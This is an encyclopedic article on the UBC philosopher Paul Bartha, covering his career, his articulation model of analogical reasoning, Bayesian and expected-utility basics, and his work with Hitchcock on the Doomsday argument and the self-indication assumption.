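# Paul Bartha: his career and his work on analogy, probability and decision

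## Career, collaborators and the standard models he starts from

Paul Bartha is a philosopher at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver. He works in logic, decision theory and the philosophy of science, and is best known for *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), a book on what makes an argument by analogy good. He has also written on probability in infinite populations, and on decisions in which one possible outcome is infinitely good or catastrophically bad. In a June 2026 interview with the radio host Farha Guerrero, transcribed as *In Conversation with Dr. Paul Bartha* (2026), he explains that philosophers have good models of rational choice and of how beliefs should change, but that people also reason constantly in ways those models capture badly. His work on all these subjects is about those ways of reasoning.

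### From mathematics to philosophy

Bartha took a B.Sc. in mathematics at the University of Toronto, according to UBC's profile *Dr. Paul Bartha*, then started a doctorate in mathematics and dropped out. After a year off, he did a master's degree and decided to move into philosophy. UBC's calendar entry, *Department of Philosophy*, lists the master's as also from Toronto.

A mathematics course got him interested. Bartha told Guerrero that his second-year professor was dissatisfied with the textbook definition of the area of a curved surface and built another from three-dimensional figures that enclose the surface and gradually shrink. The description fits what mathematicians call Minkowski content, which one finds by enclosing the surface in a shell of thickness h, dividing the shell's volume by h, and letting h go to zero. For a sphere of radius r, the shell has volume 4πr²h + πh³/3, so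 the quotient is 4πr² + πh²/3, which approaches the familiar 4πr² as h goes to zero. Bartha says he has since used the same idea in philosophy papers.

Bartha received his doctorate in philosophy from the University of Pittsburgh. In his dissertation, *Analogical Reasoning and Plausibility in the Sciences* (1994), he tried to supply a standard for telling good scientific analogies from bad ones, which he thought philosophers of science had neglected. He also thought that case-based reasoning programs, which handle a new problem by retrieving similar old ones, were of limited use in exploratory science because they work only if the factors that matter are known beforehand. The University of Pittsburgh's *Career outcomes* lists his adviser only as "Salmon". This could be Wesley Salmon, who wrote on causation and explanation, or Merrilee Salmon, who wrote on the philosophy of archaeology; both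 taught at Pittsburgh.

Bartha's first post after the doctorate was a tenure-track job at UBC, where he has stayed, gaining tenure and becoming a full professor. He has led the department twice. An older UBC profile lists him as Professor and Department Head. That first term must fall between Margaret Schabas's, which UBC says ended in 2009, and Jonathan Ichikawa's, which began in UBC's July 2022 round of appointments. The second time, in 2025–26, he was acting head. Ichikawa signed the department's graduation message as head in May 2025, and by November Bartha was signing it. Bartha also served a one-year term as president of the Canadian Philosophical Association, which ended in mid-June 2026, about a week before he spoke to Guerrero. His presidential address was on precautionary decisions.

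### Obligation, agency and other early work

Much of what Bartha published in the 1990s belongs to deontic logic, the logic of "ought" and "may". The bibliography in Philosophie.ch's *Paul Bartha* includes papers on conditional obligation (1993) and on contrary-to-duty obligation (1999), meaning a duty that comes into force only when someone has breached another. Such duties cause surprising trouble. The usual example, due to the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, has four sentences:

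- Jones ought to go and help the neighbours.
- It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
- If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
- Jones does not go.

The four statements seem consistent. But in textbook deontic logic, where "ought" means "true in every ideal world", the first two entail that Jones ought to tell the neighbours, and the last two entail that he ought not to. This logic does not allow conflicting obligations, so the four statements contradict each other, even though they describe an ordinary case of a man letting his neighbours down.

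In his 1993 paper, Bartha connects this problem to the logic of agency, which Nuel Belnap was developing at Pittsburgh. Belnap pictured time as a tree that branches towards the future. At each fork, an agent's choice closes off some branches and leaves others open. Roughly, the agent *sees to it that* something happens if it happens on every branch the choice leaves open, but not on every branch that was open before the choice. A logician can then attach an obligation to what a person does, whereas the textbook system attaches it only to how the world is. In 1995 Belnap and Bartha wrote together on a puzzle of Ruth Barcan Marcus's about one "ought" inside another, as in "landlords ought to be under an obligation to repair the heating". Bartha kept using the branching picture for years afterwards. His UBC department page, *Paul Bartha*, lists a 2012 talk called "Decisions in Branching Time".

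Bartha has also written on the history of philosophy, including articles on Leibniz's view of individual substance (1993) and Aristotle's view of boundaries and contact (2001). Aristotle held that two bodies touch when their edges are together, which raises the question of whether two edges can be in the same place and still be distinct. Bartha wrote an advanced calculus textbook, *Analysis in Vector Spaces* (2009), with Mustafa Akcoglu and Dzung Minh Ha. His book on analogy, published a year later, has a chapter on analogies between mathematical problems.

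### Collaborators

Bartha wrote his work on the Doomsday argument with Christopher Hitchcock, a philosopher of causation and probability. The argument uses our place in the order of births to forecast human extinction. Their first joint paper on it appeared in 1999. Bartha and Lawrence Pasternack edited *Pascal's Wager* (2018), a volume on Pascal's argument that the chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to bet on God. He had earlier written a paper on infinite value, "Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg" (2014), with John Barker and Alan Hájek.

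Bartha wrote his environmental work with different co-authors. He wrote "The Relatively Infinite Value of the Environment" (2017) with C. Tyler DesRoches, who took a doctorate at UBC in 2015, according to PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers. Bartha and DesRoches also wrote a 2026 paper on climate nudging, catastrophes and cost-benefit analysis with Kian Mintz-Woo, Angela Barnes Rodriguez and Daniel Steel, an affiliate of the department from UBC's school of public health.

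Bartha's doctoral students have mostly worked closer to probability. His graduate-school page, UBC's *Paul Bartha*, lists, among others, a dissertation on when to stop a clinical trial early and one on Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds in every part of a population reverses in the whole. A third defends rules for changing beliefs that generalize the Bayesian rule explained below.

### A middle ground between logic and history

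Early in the twentieth century, philosophers such as Rudolf Carnap and Hans Reichenbach hoped to make philosophy scientific with the new tools of formal logic and probability. Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) helped turn many of their successors towards the actual history of science, which looked very little like the formal reconstructions. Bartha told Guerrero that his work falls between these two approaches. He looks for patterns that recur across cases and tries to state them precisely enough to test. This goes beyond studying what Darwin was doing in the 1840s, but he does not expect to find a logic of science. He said he was carrying out some of the old programme "a little tongue-in-cheek", since any mathematical model, including his own, will be wrong somewhere.

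This is a modest position, but it makes Bartha's models harder to refute. If he grants in advance that they will fail in places, a critic has to show that a model fails on the kind of case it was built for. Much of the argument over his work is about which cases those are.

### Bayes's theorem

The standard model of belief change is Bayesian. It treats belief as a matter of degree, from 0 for certainty that a claim is false to 1 for certainty that it is true. A person's degree of belief in a hypothesis H before taking a piece of evidence E into account is its prior probability, P(H). The degree of belief afterwards is the posterior probability, P(H | E), read "the probability of H given E". Bayes's theorem connects them:

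P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose it rains on a quarter of mornings, so the prior probability of rain is 0.25. Dark clouds gather early on 90% of the mornings when it later rains and on 30% of the mornings when it stays dry. Out of 1,000 mornings, 225 of the 250 rainy ones start dark, and so do 225 of the 750 dry ones, so it rains on half of the dark mornings. The theorem gives the same answer: 0.9 × 0.25 / 0.45 = 0.5. If you see dark clouds and raise your probability of rain from 0.25 to 0.5, you *conditionalize* on them.

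The calculation is quicker with odds. Dark clouds are three times as likely on a rainy morning as on a dry one, so seeing them multiplies the prior odds of rain by three, from 1:3 to 1:1.

Bayes' theorem does not specify where the prior should come from, and the effects of a poor one can persist through many tests. A hypothesis with a prior of 0 stays at 0 whatever anyone observes. One that starts at one in a million, and then passes ten independent tests that each triple its odds, ends at about 5.6%. Had it started at 25%, the same tests would have taken it above 99.99%. Scientists have to decide which untested hypotheses deserve a prior high enough to make testing worthwhile, and Bayesians had long recognized that they needed a justification for this step. Bartha proposed in *Analogical Reasoning and Plausibility in the Sciences* that a good analogy can provide one.

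### Expected utility

The standard model of choice takes these probabilities and adds values. Bartha explained it to Guerrero with the question whether to carry an umbrella. List the possible acts as the rows of a table and the possible states of the world as the columns. Each cell is then an outcome, and it receives a number, its utility, for how good that outcome would be. Getting caught in the rain without an umbrella gets a very low one. With figures invented for the purpose, the table might look like this:

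| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 4 | 6 |
| Leave it at home | −4 | 10 |

The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities in its row, each weighted by the probability of its column. Before you look out of the window, the probability of rain is 0.25. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 6 = 5.5, and leaving it has 0.25 × (−4) + 0.75 × 10 = 6.5. The rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, so you leave the umbrella at home. After you see the clouds and conditionalize, the expected utilities are 5 for taking it and 3 for leaving it, so you take it. Taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility whenever the probability of rain is above one third.

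Doubling every utility in the table, or adding 100 to each, changes no decision, so the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. Only the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes matter, and one can measure those by offering gambles. Someone who assigns 6 to carrying an umbrella on a dry day is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble with a 5/7 chance of the best outcome (dry, hands free, 10) and a 2/7 chance of the worst (soaked, −4), because 10 × 5/7 − 4 × 2/7 = 6. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few conditions will choose as if maximizing expected utility on such a scale.

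Bartha thinks this is a very good model for most decisions. It requires the person deciding to estimate both the probabilities and the values, and in the cases that interest him people often can do neither with confidence. But he puts more weight on a different difficulty. One of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, continuity, requires that whenever one outcome is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Some people facing a catastrophe reject every such gamble. They will not accept any chance of the worst outcome, however small, in exchange for an improvement on what they already have, so no finite utility, however low, can represent how bad they consider that outcome.

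## When an argument by analogy is a good one

An argument by analogy starts from two things that are alike in some known respects and concludes that they are alike in another. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that the other planets, like the Earth, orbit the sun, get their light from it and turn on an axis, and that several have moons. He thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that they might have living creatures too. The Earth is the source domain, the familiar case Reid reasons from. A planet such as Mars is the target domain, the less familiar case he reasons about.

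In *By Parallel Reasoning*, Bartha tries to explain when an argument by analogy makes its conclusion plausible. He uses "plausible" in a weaker sense than "probable", for a hypothesis with enough initial support to deserve serious investigation. He told Guerrero that he chose this weak use of analogy because scientists need some reason to think an idea has a chance before they set up experiments. Darwin opened his case for natural selection with pigeon breeders, whose work showed that selection can change a species. In an 1860 letter, he said that natural selection, before he tested it against the facts, was probable only "in some very slight degree".

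### Why counting similarities fails

Counting similarities is the obvious way to judge an argument by analogy, but the count depends on who lists them. John Stuart Mill held that if two things agree in nine of ten known properties, the probability that they agree in any further one is 0.9. However, "orbits the sun" and "gets its light from the sun" could be one similarity or two, and someone who believes in Martians will list more similarities between Earth and Mars than someone who doesn't.

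Some similarities give no support to an argument by analogy. Bartha illustrates this in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), with an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. Among swans, "has the same colour as" has the same logical properties as "has the same length as" among line segments. Everything bears the relation to itself, the relation holds in both directions, and if A bears it to B and B bears it to C, then A bears it to C. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to conclude that line segments of the same length do.

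Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping engine, one of the most influential computer programs for drawing analogies, matches relations in one domain with relations in another, and scores a match more highly when the relations form a connected system. Bartha gives a counterexample to judging an argument by this score. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so perhaps simple organisms live on Mars, or did 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. The argument for life on Mars today gets the higher score, because present-day Mars is freezing, like the lakes. But cold makes life harder, so life is more plausible on the earlier, warmer Mars, even though it was less like the lakes.

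Other programs imitate human thinking more closely. Copycat, by Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell, solves puzzles such as how ijk should change if abc changes to abd. Most people answer ijl, and the program reaches plausible answers by a process modelled on perception. In *Analogy in the natural sciences*, Bartha (2015) objects that the mental processes behind analogy produce bad analogies as well as good ones. A program could therefore imitate them perfectly without showing which analogies to trust.

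### The articulation model

Bartha starts from how the features of the source are connected. He builds on Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science who in 1966 set out analogies as tables, with one column for the source and one for the target. Similarities run across the table and causal relations run down each column. Hesse required a causal relation in the source between the shared features and the feature to be inferred, a requirement that would rule out every analogy in mathematics. Bartha also allows other relations.

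Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. Does this make it plausible that, of all boxes with a given total edge length, the cube has the largest volume?

Someone who defends the analogy must first state the *prior association*, the connection in the source between the known features and the one to be inferred. Here it is a proof. If two adjacent sides of a rectangle add up to c and one of them has length x, the area is x(c − x). The derivative, c − 2x, is zero when x = c/2, so the rectangle with the largest area has equal sides. The proof uses the formulas for area and perimeter, the fixed perimeter, and the theorem for finding a maximum from a derivative, so these features are *critical*. Other features of rectangles are *secondary*.

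The analogy must also have *potential for generalization*, meaning that there is no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of connection could hold in the target. Bartha turns this into a test. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be the critical features of the source and Q the feature to be inferred, and mark their counterparts in the target with a star. Then Q* is plausible if

- we know that at least one of X₁*, …, Xₙ* holds in the target, and
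- we do not know of any that fails to hold there.

Boxes pass the test because they have formulas for volume and edge length, their total edge length is fixed, and a similar theorem covers functions of two variables. The conclusion is also true, since the volume xy(c − x − y) is largest when x = y = c/3. But the analogy was already a good one before anyone did this calculation.

A critical feature does not block the argument if its counterpart is unknown. Once an argument has passed, further shared features strengthen it and secondary differences weaken it.

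What counts as critical depends on the kind of prior association, and Bartha distinguishes four:

| Association | How the known features relate to the inferred one | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | They cause it or entail it | Beta-blockers affect heart rate in animals by blocking adrenaline receptors. Adrenaline acts on the human heart in the same way, so the drugs should work in people. |
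| Explanatory | It would explain them | Gravity follows an inverse-square law, which explains why it vanishes inside a hollow shell. Electric force vanishes there too, so it may follow the same law. |
| Functional | It is the purpose they serve | Peruvian potters mark their pots to show who owns them. Similar marks on ancient Moche pots may have had the same use. |
| Correlative | They go with it, for no known reason | Lightning shares twelve properties with electricity in the laboratory. Metal points attract electricity, so they may attract lightning. |

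Predictive and explanatory associations can each be either deductive or causal, which makes six types in all.

The explanatory example is Joseph Priestley's 1769 argument that electric force follows an inverse-square law because there is no electric force inside a charged spherical shell. Newton had already proved that, under an inverse-square law, a uniform shell exerts no net gravitational force on anything inside it. A narrow double cone drawn from any point inside the shell cuts it on opposite sides. The area of each patch increases with the square of its distance from the point, while its pull per unit of area decreases in the same proportion, so the two pulls cancel. For deductive explanatory arguments, Bartha requires that the hypothesis, if true, would also entail the facts in the target. Priestley's hypothesis meets this requirement because the proof depends only on geometry and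 the inverse-square law. That made the law worth testing for electricity, and it turned out to be correct.

### Life on Mars

Reid listed similarities without saying what any of them had to do with life. To apply the articulation model to his argument, someone has to supply the missing prior association by giving the best available explanation of life on Earth and picking out the features it uses. Sunlight is an obvious one, and Mars has it. In 1785 nobody knew of a critical feature that Mars lacked, so the argument passes. Mill dismissed the argument because people knew so little about the planets, but on Bartha's test this kind of ignorance does not count against it.

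In a review of *By Parallel Reasoning*, Kenny Easwaran describes how later findings changed the verdict on the argument for life on Mars several times. Life on Earth seems to need an atmosphere and liquid water, so the argument failed when astronomers found that Mars lacked these two critical features. Researchers then found that Mars had both several billion years ago, which revived the argument, but for the different conclusion that Mars once had life. The cold on Mars also seemed to be a critical difference until biologists discovered organisms living in Antarctic ice and rock, which made it a secondary one.

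The verdict could change back if, as some scientists conjecture, life began in tide pools, where the chemical conditions were unusual. A moon large enough to raise tides would then be critical, and the moons of Mars are far too small. Reid had counted moons as a similarity, but on this hypothesis their size makes them a critical difference.

The model's result therefore depends on a theory of what life needs, and such theories change. Easwaran thinks this is one of the book's main insights. An analogy is valuable partly for the research it prompts. Reid's idle speculation, for example, led people to ask what Mars is like and how life on Earth began.

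### The used-car buyer

A single shared feature gives an argument by analogy very little support, and this worried Easwaran for much of the book. He was reassured by Bartha's argument from symmetry, which begins with a woman buying a used car. If two cars are the same in every respect she cares about, it would be irrational for her to prefer one to the other.

Now suppose she knows less. Her choice depends on three features, F₁, F₂ and F₃. She knows that cars A and B agree on F₁, but she knows F₂ only for A and F₃ for neither. If she has not ruled out A, she should not rule out B either, because B might turn out to be just like A. For example, a buyer who is considering a red 2006 Toyota Prius should not rule out a car she knows only to be a red Toyota. The converse does not hold, because a buyer who wants an SUV can reject the Prius and keep the Toyota of unknown model on her list.

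Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, applies this to hypotheses in two steps. In the *reflection* step, you imagine setting aside some of what you know about the Earth until you know no more about it than Reid knew about Mars. You would know that it is a sunlit, rotating planet, but you would have no information about life on it. You should not dismiss the idea that it has life, because you might later come to take that idea seriously, as in fact you do. The *symmetry* step extends this to Mars. Your reduced knowledge of the Earth matches your knowledge of Mars in every critical respect, so you should not dismiss life on Mars either. This step adapts Bas van Fraassen's principle that "problems which are essentially the same must receive essentially the same solution". In Bartha's weaker version, if two problems *might* be essentially the same, they might have the same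 solution.

The argument works but supports only a very weak conclusion. For example, last week's winning lottery ticket won because someone bought it in time and its numbers matched the draw. You bought this week's ticket in time and haven't looked at the numbers, so by Bartha's test it is plausible that your ticket has won. In one sense that is right, since you should check. But the same is true of every other ticket, and if checking cost a million dollars, nobody should do it. A scientist with a limited budget also needs to know how probable a hypothesis is and how much it would cost to test. Bartha himself lists the worry that his criteria may be too permissive.

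### The Bayesian version

Bartha also puts the argument in terms of probability. An analogy can't raise the probability of a hypothesis H in the usual way, by conditionalizing, because its premises E are normally already known. P(E) is then 1, and P(H | E) is the same as P(H). He therefore uses analogy to set the prior, as he had proposed in his dissertation. His reasoner starts with probabilities for only some claims and extends them to an unfamiliar domain by treating it symmetrically with the familiar one, which gives the analogous hypothesis a non-negligible prior. This requires much less than the principle of indifference, which makes all the possibilities equally probable.

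Easwaran would go further and give the reasoner a range of priors, as the car buyer has a range of possible values for a car she knows little about. A hypothesis would be plausible if some of those priors were fairly high. He also notes that Bartha's framework relies on solutions to well-known problems for Bayesians, including how to treat old evidence and new theories, but doesn't provide those solutions.

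A harder case is a hypothesis that already has a prior probability. Archaeologists often change their minds about such a hypothesis after seeing a new analogy with old data. Van Fraassen objected that anyone who follows a rule for raising probabilities without new evidence will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Bartha allows such changes but gives no rule for them, which avoids the objection but leaves this use of analogy unexplained.

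### Precedent and judgment

Bartha also defends analogy by comparing science with law. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable when a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer made a customer ill. The customer had had no chance to inspect the contents. A court later extended the principle to engineers whose careless repair made a lift collapse. Another court refused to extend it to a defective crane, because the injured workman had been able to examine the crane and knew about its defects. Following precedent in this way keeps the law predictable while letting it change gradually. Bartha argues that analogy similarly helps science balance coherence with existing beliefs against new and fruitful ideas.

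Easwaran thinks this argument fails, because Bartha does not compare analogy with enough other procedures to show why courts must use it and scientists are allowed to. The two cases also differ because people make plans based on court rulings, which gives a court a reason to repeat an earlier decision even when it was not the best one. Scientists have no such reason to repeat an old explanation.

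Easwaran also complains that similarity remains imprecise. Bartha rejects a single measure for every case and proposes several models of similarity, with a role for "good judgment" in applying them. To Easwaran this seems close to giving up on a model altogether. The Mars example supports him, because whether Mars resembles the Earth in having moons depends on how one describes the moons, and the test can't settle which description to use. In *Close encounters with scientific analogies of the third kind*, Nappo (2021) argues from cases in physics, biology and economics that Bartha's classification also misses a distinct class of non-causal analogies.

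### Norton's facts of analogy

John Norton, a philosopher of science at Pittsburgh, thinks the search for a general scheme is a mistake. In *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021), he calls Bartha's theory the best developed he has found, but argues that however many conditions a theorist adds, intuitive judgment has to fill the remaining gaps. He also sees a regress, because Bartha's model relies on relations such as prediction and explanation, and a complete formal theory of analogy would need a formal theory of each.

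Norton holds that a good analogy rests on a particular fact that is true of both source and target, which he calls the fact of analogy. In 1610 Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight. They grew and then merged with it, as happens on Earth when the rising sun lights the mountain tops first. The fact of analogy here is that straight rays of sunlight cast the shadows on both bodies. Given that fact, it follows that the moon has mountains, and Galileo could calculate that the highest was about four miles high. The inference depends almost not at all on how many similarities there are between the Earth and the moon.

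Bartha agrees that no universal logic of analogy exists and says he never meant to offer one. He wants guidelines for each type of argument, somewhere between a universal logic and Norton's individual facts. He objects that the fact of analogy is often discovered only after the analogy has been drawn. For example, a general theorem covers rectangles, boxes and their higher-dimensional relatives, but anyone who already knew it would not need the analogy. Bartha also cites nineteenth-century physicists who compared the light from hydrogen, which comes only at certain frequencies, with the notes of a tuning fork or a string. They looked for whole-number ratios between the frequencies. The idea failed, but Bartha thinks it was plausible when they proposed it, even though they had no independent evidence of a common mechanism.

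Norton (2020), in *Author's responses*, agrees with almost all of this. He says he was always describing what justifies an inference from an analogy, not how scientists find analogies, and that such an inference is justified only if the fact of analogy is true. The lines in hydrogen's spectrum have a quantum-mechanical origin, so the argument from musical notes was a fallacy, whatever people thought at the time.

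Norton and Bartha are mostly answering different questions. Norton's standard is the right one for deciding whether an analogy finally supported its conclusion. But a physicist in 1871 had to decide whether to start investigating, and could not have applied that standard without knowing the investigation's outcome. Bartha's test is more useful for that decision, provided nobody treats passing it as evidence that the hypothesis is true.

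### Strong analogies and unreachable targets

Bartha restricted himself to plausibility, which left out the strongest analogies, and he told Guerrero that people have scolded him for it. Engineers, for example, put a small model of an aircraft in a wind tunnel and get very good evidence of how the real one will behave. Bartha assumed such cases were easy to explain until others told him they were hard. One difficulty is that size changes how air flows. To reproduce the flow around the full-sized aircraft, a one-tenth-scale model in ordinary air needs wind ten times as fast, and at such speeds the air may compress in ways it would not around the real aircraft. Bartha plans to return to these cases.

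He is also interested in what he calls remote targets, which investigators can't examine directly. An ancient civilization is remote in time, and a black hole is remote in distance. Human beings are ethically remote in the early stages of drug testing, when researchers have to use animals or tissue instead.

The black-hole case began with the physicist Bill Unruh, Bartha's colleague at UBC. If water pours over a fall faster than sound travels through it, sound from below cannot get back up, much as light cannot leave a black hole. Stephen Hawking predicted that black holes nevertheless emit faint radiation. Nobody has detected this radiation from a real black hole. But physicists have built laboratory versions of Unruh's sonic holes, some from ultracold quantum fluids, and have observed the sonic counterpart of Hawking's radiation.

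Some philosophers, including Radin Dardashti, Karim Thébault and Eric Winsberg, argue that such experiments can confirm Hawking's prediction for real black holes. Unruh told Bartha that he would instead call them a proof of concept. Bartha's own test favours caution because it requires at least one critical feature that we know the target has. He notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that sonic holes and black holes have no such basis of known similarities. They share equations, but whether those equations describe real black holes is part of the question. The defenders reply that theirs is a different kind of inference, which uses new laboratory evidence.

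### Language models

Bartha recalled Melanie Mitchell writing in 2020 that none of the programs for drawing analogies worked very well. Three or four years later, he read that ChatGPT beat college students on standard tests of analogy, and that nobody really knew how. About two weeks before the interview, he heard a talk on AI and his own theory. The speaker concluded that AI reasons by analogy pretty well but does not use the theory. Bartha said he doubts that the models are doing "good analogical reasoning", since they work by statistical prediction, but he added that AI "does it really well".

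The tests he mentioned, some of them puzzles with shapes, measure how well a model completes an analogy, but not whether it can tell when an analogy like Reid's makes a hypothesis worth investigating. Bartha's theory addresses the second question.

Bartha gave Guerrero four reasons why people might still need such a theory. The first is that models make mistakes, and a lawyer who relies on one may get a very bad answer. He did not think much of this argument, because the models are already pretty good. The second is that a human expert working with a program can sometimes outperform the program alone, but he did not have much faith in that reason either. He put more weight on the third, that thinking hard and finding new ideas is part of a good human life, and that people need an account of analogy they can use themselves to do this. The last is his own curiosity about what makes an analogy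 good, since he thinks he will never learn this from AI.

He gave no argument for "never", and one of his older defences of philosophy has become weaker. He used to point out that mathematicians, physicists and lawyers debate analogies in ways that look nothing like how Copycat works. But a language model can join such a debate and propose its own account of why an analogy is good. Someone would still have to judge whether that account was right, but the same is true of Bartha's account. He plans to work on the question over the coming year, and said he may end up conceding that "we do not need philosophy".

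## The Doomsday argument and the shooting room

Bartha uses analogy to explain where a reasonable prior probability can come from. In 1999 he published two papers with Christopher Hitchcock on conditionalizing, which means updating a prior on evidence, when the evidence is a fact about oneself. One paper answers the Doomsday argument about human extinction, which the physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed. The other is about the shooting room, a puzzle Leslie invented to support that argument.

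### From 5% to 98%

Monton (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank*, states the argument with two possible numbers of humans who will ever live, 200 billion and 200 trillion. After considering how humanity might end, you give the smaller number a prior probability of 5%. You also know that you are roughly the 60 billionth human.

If you reason as if you were drawn at random from all the humans who will ever live, the chance of your exact birth rank is 1 in 200 billion on the smaller total and 1 in 200 trillion on the larger. Your birth rank is therefore 1,000 times as likely on the smaller total, so the odds of that total rise from 1:19 to 1,000:19, a probability of about 98%. In the same way, drawing ball number 7 from an urn would be evidence that it holds ten numbered balls rather than ten thousand.

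Bradley and Fitelson (2003) point out in *Monty Hall, Doomsday and confirmation* that your birth rank supports a smaller total population more strongly than a larger one, whatever your priors, provided that any given rank is less likely in a larger population. But the argument doesn't show that the end is near. Someone who started by giving the smaller total a probability of one in a million would finish at about one in a thousand.

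### Two shifts that cancel

Bartha and Hitchcock (1999), in *No One Knows the Date or the Hour*, accept this step but argue that it leaves out some evidence. Given that you exist, your birth rank favours the smaller total, but your existence itself favours the larger one, because 200 trillion people give you 1,000 times as many chances to be one of them. Your existence changes the odds of the smaller total from 1:19 to 1:19,000, and your birth rank changes them back to 1:19, so its probability is 5% again.

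The principle behind the added shift is now called the self-indication assumption, which holds that your own existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers. The philosopher of physics Dennis Dieks had used something like it against the Doomsday argument in 1992, and Tomáš Kopf, Pavel Krtouš and Don Page showed in 1994 that the two shifts cancel exactly. Bostrom (2002) gives this history in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument* and adds that Bartha and Hitchcock seem to have found the reply independently.

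Treating your own existence as evidence is strange because you have always known about it. Like the premises of an analogy, it already has probability 1, so conditionalizing on it changes nothing. This problem of old evidence also arises in ordinary science. Astronomers had known about an oddity in Mercury's orbit for decades when Einstein explained it in 1915, yet it still counts as evidence for his theory. One solution is to ask what probabilities you would have if you didn't know the fact, and then how learning it would change them. Bartha and Hitchcock apply this to existence by having you imagine that you don't know whether you exist, then learn that you do, and then learn when.

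Nobody could be in that starting position, but an experiment can imitate it. Olum (2000) describes one in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, and notes that Bartha and Hitchcock discuss similar cases. An experimenter has a very large pool of volunteers and flips a coin. On heads she picks ten at random and puts them in rooms 1 to 10. On tails she picks a thousand and puts them in rooms 1 to 1,000. If you find yourself in a room, you should be about 99% sure of tails, because tails made it 100 times as likely that she would pick you. If you then see that your room number is 10 or lower, your confidence in tails should return to 50%.

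If she had decided beforehand to include you whatever happened, being in a room would give you no evidence about the coin, and a low number would make you 99% sure of heads. The Doomsday argument works if and only if your existence was guaranteed in this way. Olum thinks the guarantee is the wrong model, because the experimenter can give it to at most ten people, and the other 990 on tails could not reason as you do. Nothing in the real world seems to select particular people for such a guarantee.

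Dieks (2007) reaches the same result without the self-indication assumption. He argues that your ordinary estimate of the risk already depends on knowing what year it is. If you forgot the date, your probabilities would change drastically, and learning it again would only restore them. This is a better way to support Bartha and Hitchcock's conclusion, since forgetting the date is much easier to imagine than not knowing whether you exist.

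### The presumptuous philosopher

The main objection to the self-indication assumption comes from a story by Bostrom. In 2100, physicists have two remaining theories of the universe and think them equally likely. One implies a trillion trillion observers and the other a trillion trillion trillion. The physicists are preparing a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother. The philosopher argues that the second theory is a trillion times more likely, because it implies a trillion times as many observers and the philosopher exists.

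In the Doomsday case, birth rank cancels the boost to the larger total. Bostrom says it can't here, because nobody knows their rank among all observers if there may be aliens. The assumption also makes it certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers, if that had any chance of being true to begin with. He traces the mistake to treating you as a random draw from everyone who might have existed. If a messenger picked a possible person at random and reported that this person existed, that would be evidence for a large population, but you could never have received a report that you don't exist.

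Monton replies that the Doomsday shift requires only a property that equally many people have on either hypothesis, which need not be a birth rank. His example is that he was alone in a certain office in Lexington, Kentucky, during one minute of August 2001. The chance that he would be that person is again smaller the more people there are, so the philosopher could use such a property to cancel the boost. This works for the human case, where both hypotheses agree about the past, but less well in cosmology. A universe with a trillion times as many observers also has far more chances to produce a person in such an office, so that person's existence would again favour the larger universe.

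Olum mostly accepts the philosopher's conclusion. If everyone agreed on a single theory in which there were many universes, some a trillion times larger than others, everyone would expect to be in a large one, and he sees no reason to treat possible universes differently from actual ones. He also finds an odd jump in the rival view. If God creates ten billion people on tails and some smaller number on heads, your probability of heads on that view, before you learn anything about your position, stays at 1/2 as the smaller number falls from a thousand to ten to one, then drops to 0 when the number reaches zero.

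Olum suggests avoiding this problem by giving a theory a lower prior the more observers it implies. If a stranger promises you ten million dollars tomorrow for one dollar today, you probably keep your dollar, so you must trust such promises less as they get bigger. But applying the same discount to theories about humanity's future would cancel the shift in probability that your existence provides, and the reply to the Doomsday argument depends on that shift.

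Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković replied to Olum in 2003, arguing that his defence fails but that one can consistently reject both the self-indication assumption and the Doomsday argument. In *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, Ćirković also finds the arguments for the assumption flawed or inconclusive, and says that anyone who wants to avoid the Doomsday conclusion needs another way to do so.

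Adelstein (2024), in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, denies that there is one. Adelstein imagines a device that will destroy the world only if a random number generator, choosing from 1 to 50, picks 47. Otherwise humanity will survive and become enormous. In Adelstein's view, someone who rejects the self-indication assumption should expect 47. With the factor of 1,000 used above, the probability of 47 rises from 2% to about 95%. The self-indication assumption also has strange results, but they concern what the world is already like. It gives no reason to expect an unlikely future event merely because many people would exist as a result.

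The assumption may still be bad news for humanity. Katja Grace argued in 2010 that it favours worlds in which many civilizations reach our stage and few get much further, since those worlds contain more observers like us. One of Adelstein's replies is that if there are infinitely many observers anyway, such worlds do not contain more of them. Simpson's *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) gives a version of the Doomsday argument that accounts for how observers are spread through space. In this version, favouring worlds with more observers overall does not change the number expected here. Simpson puts the risk of a global catastrophe at about 0.2% a year, or roughly 18% over a century.

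The dispute is still open. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) uses the self-indication assumption as a premise. If it holds, we should expect a crowded universe, and since we see no sign of other civilizations, something may be suppressing them. In *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, Burock (2025) argues that the whole debate wrongly treats observers as special, when the same reasoning applies to anything one might have selected.

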